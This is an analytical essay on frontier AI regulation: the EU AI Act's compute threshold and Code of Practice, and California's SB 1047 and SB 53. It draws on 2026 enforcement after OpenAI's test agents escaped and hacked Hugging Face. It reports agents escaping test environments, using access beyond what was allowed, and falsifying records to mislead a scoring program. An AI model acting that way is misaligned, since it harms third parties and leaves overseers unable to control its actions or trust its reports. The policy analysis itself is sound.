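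The Commission preferred option 3+, which judged a system's risk by its use. If a bank used a Larch model to decide who got a loan, the system would have to meet rules on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Larch's model for writing software would face no such rules, even if it could break into many company networks.

The cost estimates assume that the average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. The Commission estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000, which it called roughly 4–5% of the development cost, although those figures give 3.5–4.1%. It applied the percentage to €65 billion, the highest forecast of AI investment in the EU in 2025, to get about €3 billion. It then assumed that only 5% to 15% of applications would be high-risk.

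The Commission put no figure on the harm the law would prevent. A table in its draft listed the reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights as "Not quantifiable". This is understandable for harms such as discrimination, but it means the choice between options depended on judgment, and nobody can now check whether the law prevented as much harm as the Commission expected.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first draft of the AI Act's assessment after a meeting in December 2020. According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), the draft concentrated on the legal form of the options and neglected their content. The Board asked how anyone could reliably identify high risks when AI systems are complex, keep adapting and behave unpredictably. It also asked how a changing list of high-risk products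 could give companies legal certainty. In March 2021 it approved a second draft but noted that the draft still did not clearly justify or source its cost figures.

The Board's question about identifying risks was a good one and could have led to a discussion of what would happen if AI gained new abilities, but neither opinion mentions general-purpose models. The final assessment has a short section on how the problem would evolve. It predicts more voluntary ethics codes, a possible public backlash and the use of AI in more parts of life, but does not forecast what AI systems would be able to do. A footnote elsewhere states that most AI systems were still rule-based, meaning they followed instructions written by programmers instead of learning from data.

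The Commission was writing rules for the AI products that businesses were then buying, and few of those used a general-purpose language model. The omission looks careless in hindsight because OpenAI had announced GPT-3, one such model, almost a year before the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission listed autonomous and unpredictable behaviour among the features of AI that cause problems, but it expected the danger to depend on where people used a system.

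The assessment did include a plan for evaluating the law. The Commission proposed counting serious incidents twice a year, both in total and as a share of the applications in use, and reviewing the law five years after it took effect.

### How general-purpose models entered the text

The member states' governments agreed their position on the Act in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared. According to Futurium's *Council of EU*, they wanted some of the high-risk requirements to apply to general-purpose systems, but left the details to a later measure "based on a consultation and detailed impact assessment". In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed placing duties directly on the developers of such systems. The two sides reached a compromise on 8 December 2023. JD Supra reports that it included rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those posing "systemic risks".

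The Act entered into force in August 2024. It requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

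No assessment comparable to the one from 2021 seems to have accompanied these duties. The governments had promised an assessment for the later measure, but the final text imposed the duties without waiting for that assessment. The industry federation BusinessEurope had asked for one, complaining that broad regulation of general-purpose AI contradicted the law's risk-based approach and had not been in the Commission's draft.

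The argument for going ahead without a full assessment was that one would have taken many months and had little evidence to use, and that the duties applied to a small number of rich companies. But the 2021 figures could not replace an assessment, since a model that costs €50 million to train costs about 300 times as much as the Commission's average system. More importantly, without an assessment, nobody had to compare ways of deciding which models were dangerous or write down what the new duties should achieve. Anyone evaluating this part of the Act therefore has less to compare the results with than someone evaluating the part on high-risk uses.

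### Why the law counts computation

The Act applies its stricter duties mainly to models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, or basic calculations.

Developers can estimate this number before training starts. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. If Larch trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, it uses about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and stays below the threshold. If it doubles the training data, it uses about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and exceeds the threshold. Larch must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will.

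Legislators chose computation because larger training runs had generally produced more capable models, and because computation is much easier to measure than capability. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it bought. A high threshold also spares small companies, since a training run of this size costs tens of millions of dollars. California's law uses a threshold ten times as high.

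The presumption can be wrong in either direction, so the Act allows for exceptions. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as test results and the number of business users. The Commission can change the threshold by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they extend the period. It does not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

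When negotiators agreed on the 10²⁵ threshold, it covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted about 30 models above it. The threshold now covers many models that are no longer among the most capable, but it very probably also covers Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking ability caused concern in 2026. It has succeeded in making sure that the most capable models get some scrutiny.

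The computation threshold is less useful for telling which of those models is more dangerous. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was newer and more capable. It argued that OpenAI could gain more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from building another very large one. Both models were probably above the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so the Act treated them alike. Epoch AI also expected later models to use more training computation again, so computation is still a guide to ability, though a less reliable one.

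The threshold also doesn't count the computation a model uses after training. In AISI's simulated attacks, models were still improving at the highest token limit, and Astra needed more than a day to break through a browser's defences. A developer could train a model with just under 10²⁵ operations and then sell it with enough computing power to work for days. The Commission could designate that model, but only after somebody noticed its capabilities.

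It isn't clear whether the threshold should go up or down. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁵ operations in August 2024 would need only about 9 × 10²³ by December 2026, so a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger would have to fall by a factor of 11. But Epoch AI also found that the largest training runs were growing at least fourfold each year. A threshold meant to catch only the most advanced models would have to rise about 25-fold by then, to roughly 2.5 × 10²⁶.

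The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the compute threshold as those models improve. But if the concern is weapons or hacking, there is reason to lower it, because a model that can help an attacker can still do so after a better one appears. An impact assessment in 2023 could have forced legislators to choose between these aims.

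### What the Code of Practice requires before release

The Act requires a developer to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but does not specify how. The Commission therefore had independent experts write a code of practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the law. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab48. Meta refused to sign when the code appeared.

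The Code's safety and security chapter turns much of what companies had done voluntarily into a common procedure, and overlaps with many of the criteria SaferAI used to score frameworks. A signatory must adopt a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model. The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation of people.

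For these risks, the company defines tiers, which are measurable levels based at least partly on a model's capabilities. At least one tier must be above any that the company's models have reached. The company must also estimate when it will build a model that goes beyond the highest tier reached so far. Regulators can later compare this estimate with what happened.

The company must then apply a safety margin. The Code says the margin should allow for the possibility that models improve after the assessment, tests miss some of their abilities, or safeguards fail. Suppose Larch sets a tier at breaking into ten practice networks, the point at which its experts expect serious danger. It thinks better tools could help users break into two more networks with a released model, and its testers might miss another two. It should then act when a model breaks into six in a test. It also has to allow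 for criminals getting past its filters, which a count of networks doesn't measure.

The Code gives no number for the margin. In late 2025, a company that expected hacking ability to double every eight months could have calculated a margin in good faith that would have turned out to be too small by spring 2026, given the models released then. But the Code requires the company to explain its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, so an official could ask why it had assumed eight months.

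Before releasing a model, the company must conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable and explain why in a model report. The report describes the tests, the safeguards and the conditions under which the company's argument would no longer hold. The AI Office should receive it by the time the model goes on sale, though a company acting in good faith can send a short interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 working days later. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months.

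The company must explain itself to the AI Office, but does not need its approval before releasing the model. The system resembles Anthropic's Risk Reports, with the important difference that a public authority reads the report and can ask for more information. Outsiders may learn less, because the Code only requires companies to publish summaries, and only where this is necessary to deal with the risks.

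### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

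The AI Office used its powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and the training-data summaries the companies had not published.

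The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had escaped from tests, first in October and again on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law required, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she says that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

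Her explanation points to a limit of any reporting duty. Under the Code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI did not discover its part in the Hugging Face breach until a week later, so a shorter deadline would not have helped, though better monitoring of tests would have.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

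### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Any such case may depend on whether the Act applies to these incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute this. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* answered that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

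On that reading, Larch could run a dangerous test with poor isolation and break no rule until the model escaped, because the law would not clearly require Larch to prevent the escape. Bloomberg's sources describe a more useful argument, that the companies failed to assess risks properly during their internal research. The Act gives this argument some support, because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to address risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use.

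The argument is probably strongest for OpenAI's agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU by July, the exclusion for testing before sale should not cover them. The unreleased research model did most of the damage, but it is much closer to what the exclusion protects, so the Commission may have a weaker case against it.

OpenAI's framework had nearly the same gap. Signatories of the Code have promised to assess risk throughout a model's life, including through lighter tests during development. Virkkunen also maintains that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. But a voluntary code cannot extend a law, and a court would have to decide whether the Commission can enforce a promise that goes further than the Act.

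### The delays of 2026

While the Commission was preparing to enforce the newer rules, the EU postponed many of the older ones. The Commission proposed the amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, and they entered into force on 27 July 2026. They did not change the duties for general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028.

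According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the official reason for the delay was that technical standards and other support for companies were not ready. A jump in capabilities had little to do with it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus delayed the rules without fixing the main problem, their excessive demands on high-risk systems. As a result, the rules that the Commission assessed in detail in 2021 will take effect more than six years after the proposal, while those that legislators added without such an assessment already apply.

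The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission already knew about deepfakes, which the 2021 assessment defined in its glossary, but legislators still needed a new prohibition once the technology became cheap and widely available.

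### Which rules coped with more capable models

The 2021 approach of regulating AI by its use failed first. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance, so legislators had to add a second system of rules before they adopted the law. They were lucky that the Act was still unfinished. If it had passed in early 2022, they would have needed an amendment, and the Omnibus amendment took eight months even though its main purpose was to give companies more time.

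The broad duties added in 2023 have held up much better. Nobody had to rewrite them when models learned to find unknown flaws in browsers, because a duty to assess systemic risks covers new risks too. The Code was also more complete than at least one leading company's policy. It listed hacking as a risk in July 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy still had no hacking threshold when the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview. The Code therefore covered the right danger, but this doesn't show that it changed what Anthropic did.

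Broad duties last partly because they leave so much open. A company can comply with a duty to reduce risks by setting a small safety margin and explaining it well, and the Commission has not yet shown what it would reject. The boundary around testing is weak because it is fairly definite, and it left it unclear how the law applied to the summer's most serious incidents. As with OpenAI's framework, an appraiser could have found that problem by reading the text.

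### The case for and against fixed numbers in law

A compute threshold such as 10²⁵ floating-point operations is hard to dispute, because a developer can work out whether it has passed it by doing arithmetic. OpenAI, by contrast, had to interpret vague words before it could class Astra as Critical. A company also cannot quietly raise the legal threshold when it becomes inconvenient. The threshold binds every company that sells in the EU, which helps address Anthropic's complaint that a firm acting alone loses business to its rivals.

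The main objection to a numerical threshold is that it goes out of date while still in force. Companies may design models to stay just below it, and officials may pay too little attention to those models. A fixed capability threshold would measure the danger more directly, but it would also go out of date. Mythos Preview's perfect results on Cybench suggest that if legislators had chosen a score on a public hacking test in 2023, the newest models would all have reached the maximum by 2026. Developers would also have had a reason to make their models do badly on that test.

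These objections apply much more strongly to using a compute threshold to decide which models are dangerous than to using one to decide which developers must check for danger. A developer whose harmless model is wrongly included has to run tests and write a report, but if the law banned models above the threshold, that developer would lose its product. The Act mostly uses its 10²⁵ threshold to decide who must check. It leaves the harder judgment of what is dangerous to tests, tiers and margins, which companies can revise as models change.

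The Commission can change the Act's training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations when it considers this necessary. The weakness of this arrangement is that the Commission has no fixed date for reviewing the figure and never has to explain leaving it unchanged. Legislators could have required it to confirm or replace the figure every year and publish its reasons, including whether the threshold was meant to follow the most advanced models or a fixed level of danger.

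## California's frontier AI laws: how much evidence a rule should wait for

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from releasing AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. He thought the bill rested on too little evidence about how the technology would develop. A year later he signed a less restrictive law, which mostly makes companies publish their safety plans and follow them. In November 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, a panel he had convened recommended rules similar to several parts of the vetoed bill.

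### What each bill required

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Both bills use a training computation threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models to cover.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | SB 53 (signed September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
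| **Before training** | A written safety protocol, protection against theft, and the ability to shut the model down | No separate duty |
| **Before release** | Tests, reasonable safeguards, and no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | A published report that summarises the company's risk assessment |
| **Outside checks** | A yearly audit by a third party | None, but the company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
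| **Reporting incidents** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| **Largest fine** | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047's definition of critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The company would have been the first to judge whether the risk was unreasonable. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explains that the company would also have had to send its safety plan to the state attorney general, who could have held it liable if its model caused harm or an imminent threat.

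SB 53 has no general ban on releasing dangerous models. If Larch concludes that its new model could help criminals shut down a power grid, it has to publish a summary of that finding, but it can still release the model unless its own framework forbids it. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom said it "does a little, not enough".

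### The veto and the state's expert report

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He thought the bill should also have considered whether a company was using its model in a high-risk setting.

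In a California State Senate press release, Wiener rejected the suggestion that SB 1047 lacked evidence and replied that some of the leading minds in AI had helped to write it. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi wrote that Newsom had called for safety protocols while rejecting a bill whose main effect would have been to make companies write, publish and follow their own. That summary leaves out SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, and it fits SB 53 better.

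A larger problem with the veto message is that Newsom did not say what analysis would have satisfied him. METR first published measurements of AI time horizons in March 2025, six months after the veto. Estimates of such trends can also be badly wrong, as AISI's late-2025 estimate for hacking was. A legislature that had waited for a trend in 2025 would have based its law on the wrong one.

After the veto, Newsom asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to lead an expert group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The group accepted evidence beyond observed harm, including history, modelling and simulations. It noted that nobody had to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do enormous damage. The group was unsure whether those who feared the most extreme risks from AI were right, but thought that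 inaction would be very harmful if they were.

The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It drew partly on the history of tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding even after evidence of harm was available. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *What makes good AI law part 2*, the group concluded from this that disclosure isn't enough unless someone independent checks it, and that companies that disclose early and submit to checks may face fewer lawsuits later. SB 53 requires disclosure but does not require independent checks.

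### How SB 53 holds a company to its own framework

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, its safeguards, security, internal governance and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If the developer breaks its framework, the attorney general can seek a fine. This makes SB 53 much more than a transparency law, because no company previously faced a fine specifically for breaking its safety framework.

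The law also requires the framework to explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. About every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks. But the company must review safeguards before using a model internally only if the use is "extensive". OpenAI's framework has a similar limit, and the July breach happened during testing.

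The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow, covering only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Another weakness of the promise-keeping rule is that a vaguer framework is harder to violate. Suppose Larch has promised not to release a model that enters six practice networks until its filters work, while its rival Birch has promised only to apply "appropriate safeguards" to models with "significantly elevated" risk. Each company then releases a model that enters seven networks and has no filters. The attorney general needs only the test result to prove that Larch broke the law. To prove that Birch did, he has to persuade a court that the risk was significantly elevated and that having no filters was inappropriate. Larch is therefore much more likely to pay a penalty, even though the two models are equally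 dangerous.

Larch may also change its promise, for example by raising its threshold from six networks to eight, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and published a long explanation. SB 53 does not forbid such a change.

Lawyers at a company like Larch will probably advise it to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI each cover their legal duties in a document separate from their better-known framework. They might do this to keep their ambitious promises away from the courts, but a separate document may simply be easier to keep in line with several laws. Someone could test the first explanation by scoring how specific frameworks were before and after January 2026.

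The fine gives companies little reason to hold back a valuable model. A million dollars is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company with these duties. If such a company earned all its revenue from one product, delaying that product by a day would cost it more than a million dollars. The threat of a public lawsuit may deter companies more.

### Whether to act before the evidence arrives

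The choice between SB 1047 and SB 53 illustrates a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early in its life, but nobody can foresee which changes it needs. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and the public depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people could correct cheaply once they discovered a mistake, rather than concluding that governments should regulate early or late.

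For AI, the same problem is often called the "evidence dilemma". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes it as a choice between acting early, which may entrench ineffective rules, and acting late, which may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued for regulating sooner in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They noted that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent decades asking for more research while the harm continued. They also argued that the available evidence about AI is biased, because companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose, and because familiar harms are easier to study than new ones. In their view, legislators who demand strong proof before regulating let the companies decide when that proof arrives. They wanted the first regulations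 to make companies disclose evidence.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues agree with much of this. Their paper *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) proposes rules that encourage testing before release, more disclosure, protection for outside researchers and monitoring for harm after release. The results would determine which stricter rules follow. But this approach lets a legislature that is unsure whether models are dangerous require reports and wait before imposing costly limits. Casper and his co-authors worry that the legislature would then keep waiting for more reports and never impose the limits.

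We can estimate how much AI improves while lawmakers wait for evidence. Fifteen months passed between the veto of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect. In that time, the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete would grow about ninefold if it doubles every 4.7 months, or less than fourfold if it doubles every eight months, as AISI believed in late 2025. Spending a year or two gathering evidence is reasonable for most products, but with AI the evidence may describe systems that nobody uses any more.

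Acting early on a wrong guess also causes problems, as the EU found when it built a law around particular uses of AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give these problems more weight in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base restrictions on it, so they favour resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage whatever turns out to be dangerous. For example, software makers can fix flaws faster, and governments can monitor incidents better. They fear that restricting powerful models to a few companies would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on those companies' security.

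Resilience is worth building whether the pessimists or the optimists are right, but it works better for harms that people can recover from. A hospital can restore its computers from back-ups, while an engineered pandemic could kill millions before defences caught up. Resilience also takes time to build, so a government that relies on it still has to decide when to start.

In a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, Holden Karnofsky offers if-then commitments as a compromise. A legislature could write one into law today, and its requirements would take effect only once there was evidence that a model had reached a set capability threshold. That would require a test for the threshold and people who can run the test safely. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 sets a capability threshold, though SB 53 makes companies describe their own.

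### The first year of SB 53

Singer and colleagues report that, in the year after SB 53 passed, risks that had been hypothetical became serious and documented. They still consider the law a critical first step because it produces evidence for later policy. They recommend that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

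Singer and colleagues know the "trust but verify" approach well but are not neutral judges of it. One of them, Cuéllar, co-led the expert group that proposed it and has joined Anthropic since they wrote their report.

Their recommendation on incidents is easy to understand after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. SB 53 requires a company to report a "critical safety incident", and most of the definition depends on death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale described above. Nobody died in the breach. It could have qualified in one other way, if a model had deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of the agents did falsify records to mislead a scoring program, but a lawyer could dispute whether the breach met almost any other part of that definition. So the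 state's incident rule probably did not clearly cover the best-known AI safety incident of its first year.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that he called the breach "only one of 80 known incidents". Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, adds that Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that Bonta was singling it out over a problem every major AI developer had identified.

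Neither news report mentions a claim under SB 53, but the law may still play a part, because a suit under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on violations of other statutes. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that Bonta is seeking fines of only $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53. But the older laws offer him more than fines. He has also asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026).

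Bonta's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Given hindsight bias, a court should give more weight to what OpenAI's staff had written down by early July.

### Whether SB 1047 would have prevented the breach

Most of SB 1047 would have made little difference, even if the research model was large and costly enough for the bill to cover. Its ban applied to releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and reasonable evaluation, but OpenAI was running an evaluation. The duty to be able to shut the model down would not have helped either, because OpenAI did not know it needed to do so.

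An annual auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's monitors did not cover hacking tests. But the auditor would have been checking whether the company followed its protocol, and so would have had grounds to object only if the protocol required those tests to be monitored.

The bill's reporting rule is the part most likely to have helped. It covered AI that acted without a user's request and critical failures of technical controls, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI's staff found the compromise of its shared service on 5 July. If the company had treated this as reportable, the deadlines would have been as follows.

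| Rule | Time allowed | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert panel's proposal**, November 2026 | 48 hours | 7 July |
| **SB 1047** | 72 hours | 8 July |
| **SB 53** | 15 days | 20 July |

The agents began their attack on Hugging Face on 11 July. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have had a report three days earlier, whereas the SB 53 deadline fell on the day OpenAI discovered the breach on its own. Three days is not long for a government office to understand a technical report and intervene. The SB 1047 deadline might have helped more inside OpenAI, where someone would have had to explain the compromise to the state in writing before or soon after hacking tests resumed on 7 July. But staff did not think the incident was that serious, so they might have decided no report was due.

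### Which predictions can now be checked

People on both sides made claims in 2024 and 2025 that later events bear on.

| Claim | Made by | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, specialised models may prove as dangerous as the largest | Newsom, 2024 | Not so far |
| SB 1047 would stifle innovation | Technology companies, 2024 | Unknown, because it never took effect |
| Voluntary commitments are unenforceable and rarely work out well | Wiener, 2024 | Partly supported |
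| The state would have to enforce SB 53 through press reports, tips and suspicion | Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025 | Supported |
| SB 53 will produce useful evidence | The law's supporters, 2025 | Too early to tell |

Newsom's claim about small models was reasonable, and it may still come true as training becomes cheaper. But the hacking abilities that alarmed people in 2026 appeared first in models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the richest developers, so a rule aimed at the most expensive models would have targeted the right ones. The events of July count more strongly against his preference for judging a system by its setting, because the model that did most of the damage was in a test and had no customers.

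Brice (2024) recounts in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that technology companies called SB 1047 an innovation killer. AI advanced quickly in California during the first year of SB 53, but this is little evidence of how a stricter bill with a ban on risky releases would affect innovation.

The evidence for Wiener's claim about voluntary commitments is mixed. Anthropic withdrew its central promise, but it and OpenAI later paused valuable work without a law requiring them to. Enforceability matters most when a company doesn't want to stop, and both companies were under public pressure when they paused in 2026.

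The clearest success was a warning from the lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) said the law included no systematic way to check whether companies complied. The state learned of the July breach from public announcements, and its attorney general then had to use subpoenas to look for other breaches.

Evidence changed policy in 2026, as Bommasani and colleagues had hoped, but the best-known evidence came from break-ins and from voluntary announcements by victims and companies. What companies send the Office of Emergency Services is confidential, but the office must publish an anonymous summary of reported incidents each year from 2027. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 should be judged by the value of the information it produces, and the summary will be the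 first chance to do that from the state's own records. If the summary lists few incidents while Bonta knows of 80, the law's definition of an incident is too narrow.

From 2027, a California state department must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, which determine who the law covers. Only the legislature can act on the advice. The EU has no such schedule for reviewing its computation threshold.

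Supporters of resilience can point out that Hugging Face limited the damage by detecting the intruders and shutting them out, without help from any AI law. But attackers are also improving. UK prime minister Andy Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. Some of that rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

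### Audits, shutdown powers and safety evidence before release

Other states have mostly copied SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. The legislature first passed a version that, like SB 1047, would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits that ban.

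Illinois has gone further on verification by requiring annual audits from 2028. This addresses the main complaint about SB 53, but a year is a long time in AI development. If hacking time horizons keep doubling every 4.7 months, they will grow almost sevenfold between December 2026 and January 2028. A company could also train, use and retire a model between two audits. The audits will be most useful for checking practices that outlast any one model, such as whether the company monitors all its tests.

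California began by setting standards for AI auditors in two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026, but the laws do not require any company to hire one (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). Auditors' independence is a problem. Rif Saurous of METR told state senators that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want to keep working with them.

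Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the expert panel's proposals of 18 November would have the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Independent testing would be mandatory, and officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would also set baseline standards for all companies during training, development and release. This would reduce the advantage of writing a vague framework, since Larch and Birch would have to meet the same minimum.

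The bill that Newsom vetoed included both independent audits and the ability to shut models down. Alondra Nelson, a member of the new panel, co-wrote the paper about evidence-based policy with Bommasani and others. Her position in 2026 is consistent with that paper, because she asked for evidence and there is now evidence. That doesn't settle whether waiting was wise. By waiting, the state avoided two years under a law with some flaws but had weaker rules during the summer of 2026. The weaker rules turned out to do fairly little harm, largely because the agents were trying to cheat on a test rather than do damage.

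None of the proposals was law by early December. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin argues that legislators have at most about nine months, because AI might then begin to do essentially all the work of developing its successors. If he is right, the ordinary pace of legislation is too slow, but his deadline rests on the same kind of forecast that has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress.

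The UK has no law on frontier AI safety, but a parliamentary committee has proposed one that would require more before release than SB 53 does. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the absence of safety evidence before release. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

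The committee wants companies to submit safety assessments to independent scrutiny before they deploy a high-risk system, and to repeat the assessments when the system's capabilities, safeguards or uses change materially. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* adds that a new regulator could delay or prohibit a release, and pause risky training and testing. The regulator's powers would therefore cover tests like the one OpenAI was running in July. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, with technical advice from AISI.

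Such a rule would make missing or poor evidence count against release. Under SB 53, Larch can usually release a model whose dangers nobody has studied well, as long as it follows its framework and publishes what it knows. Under the committee's proposal, Larch would have to show that the model was acceptably safe. This resembles the "cannot rule out" standard that Anthropic and OpenAI applied to biological risk, except that a public authority would enforce it.

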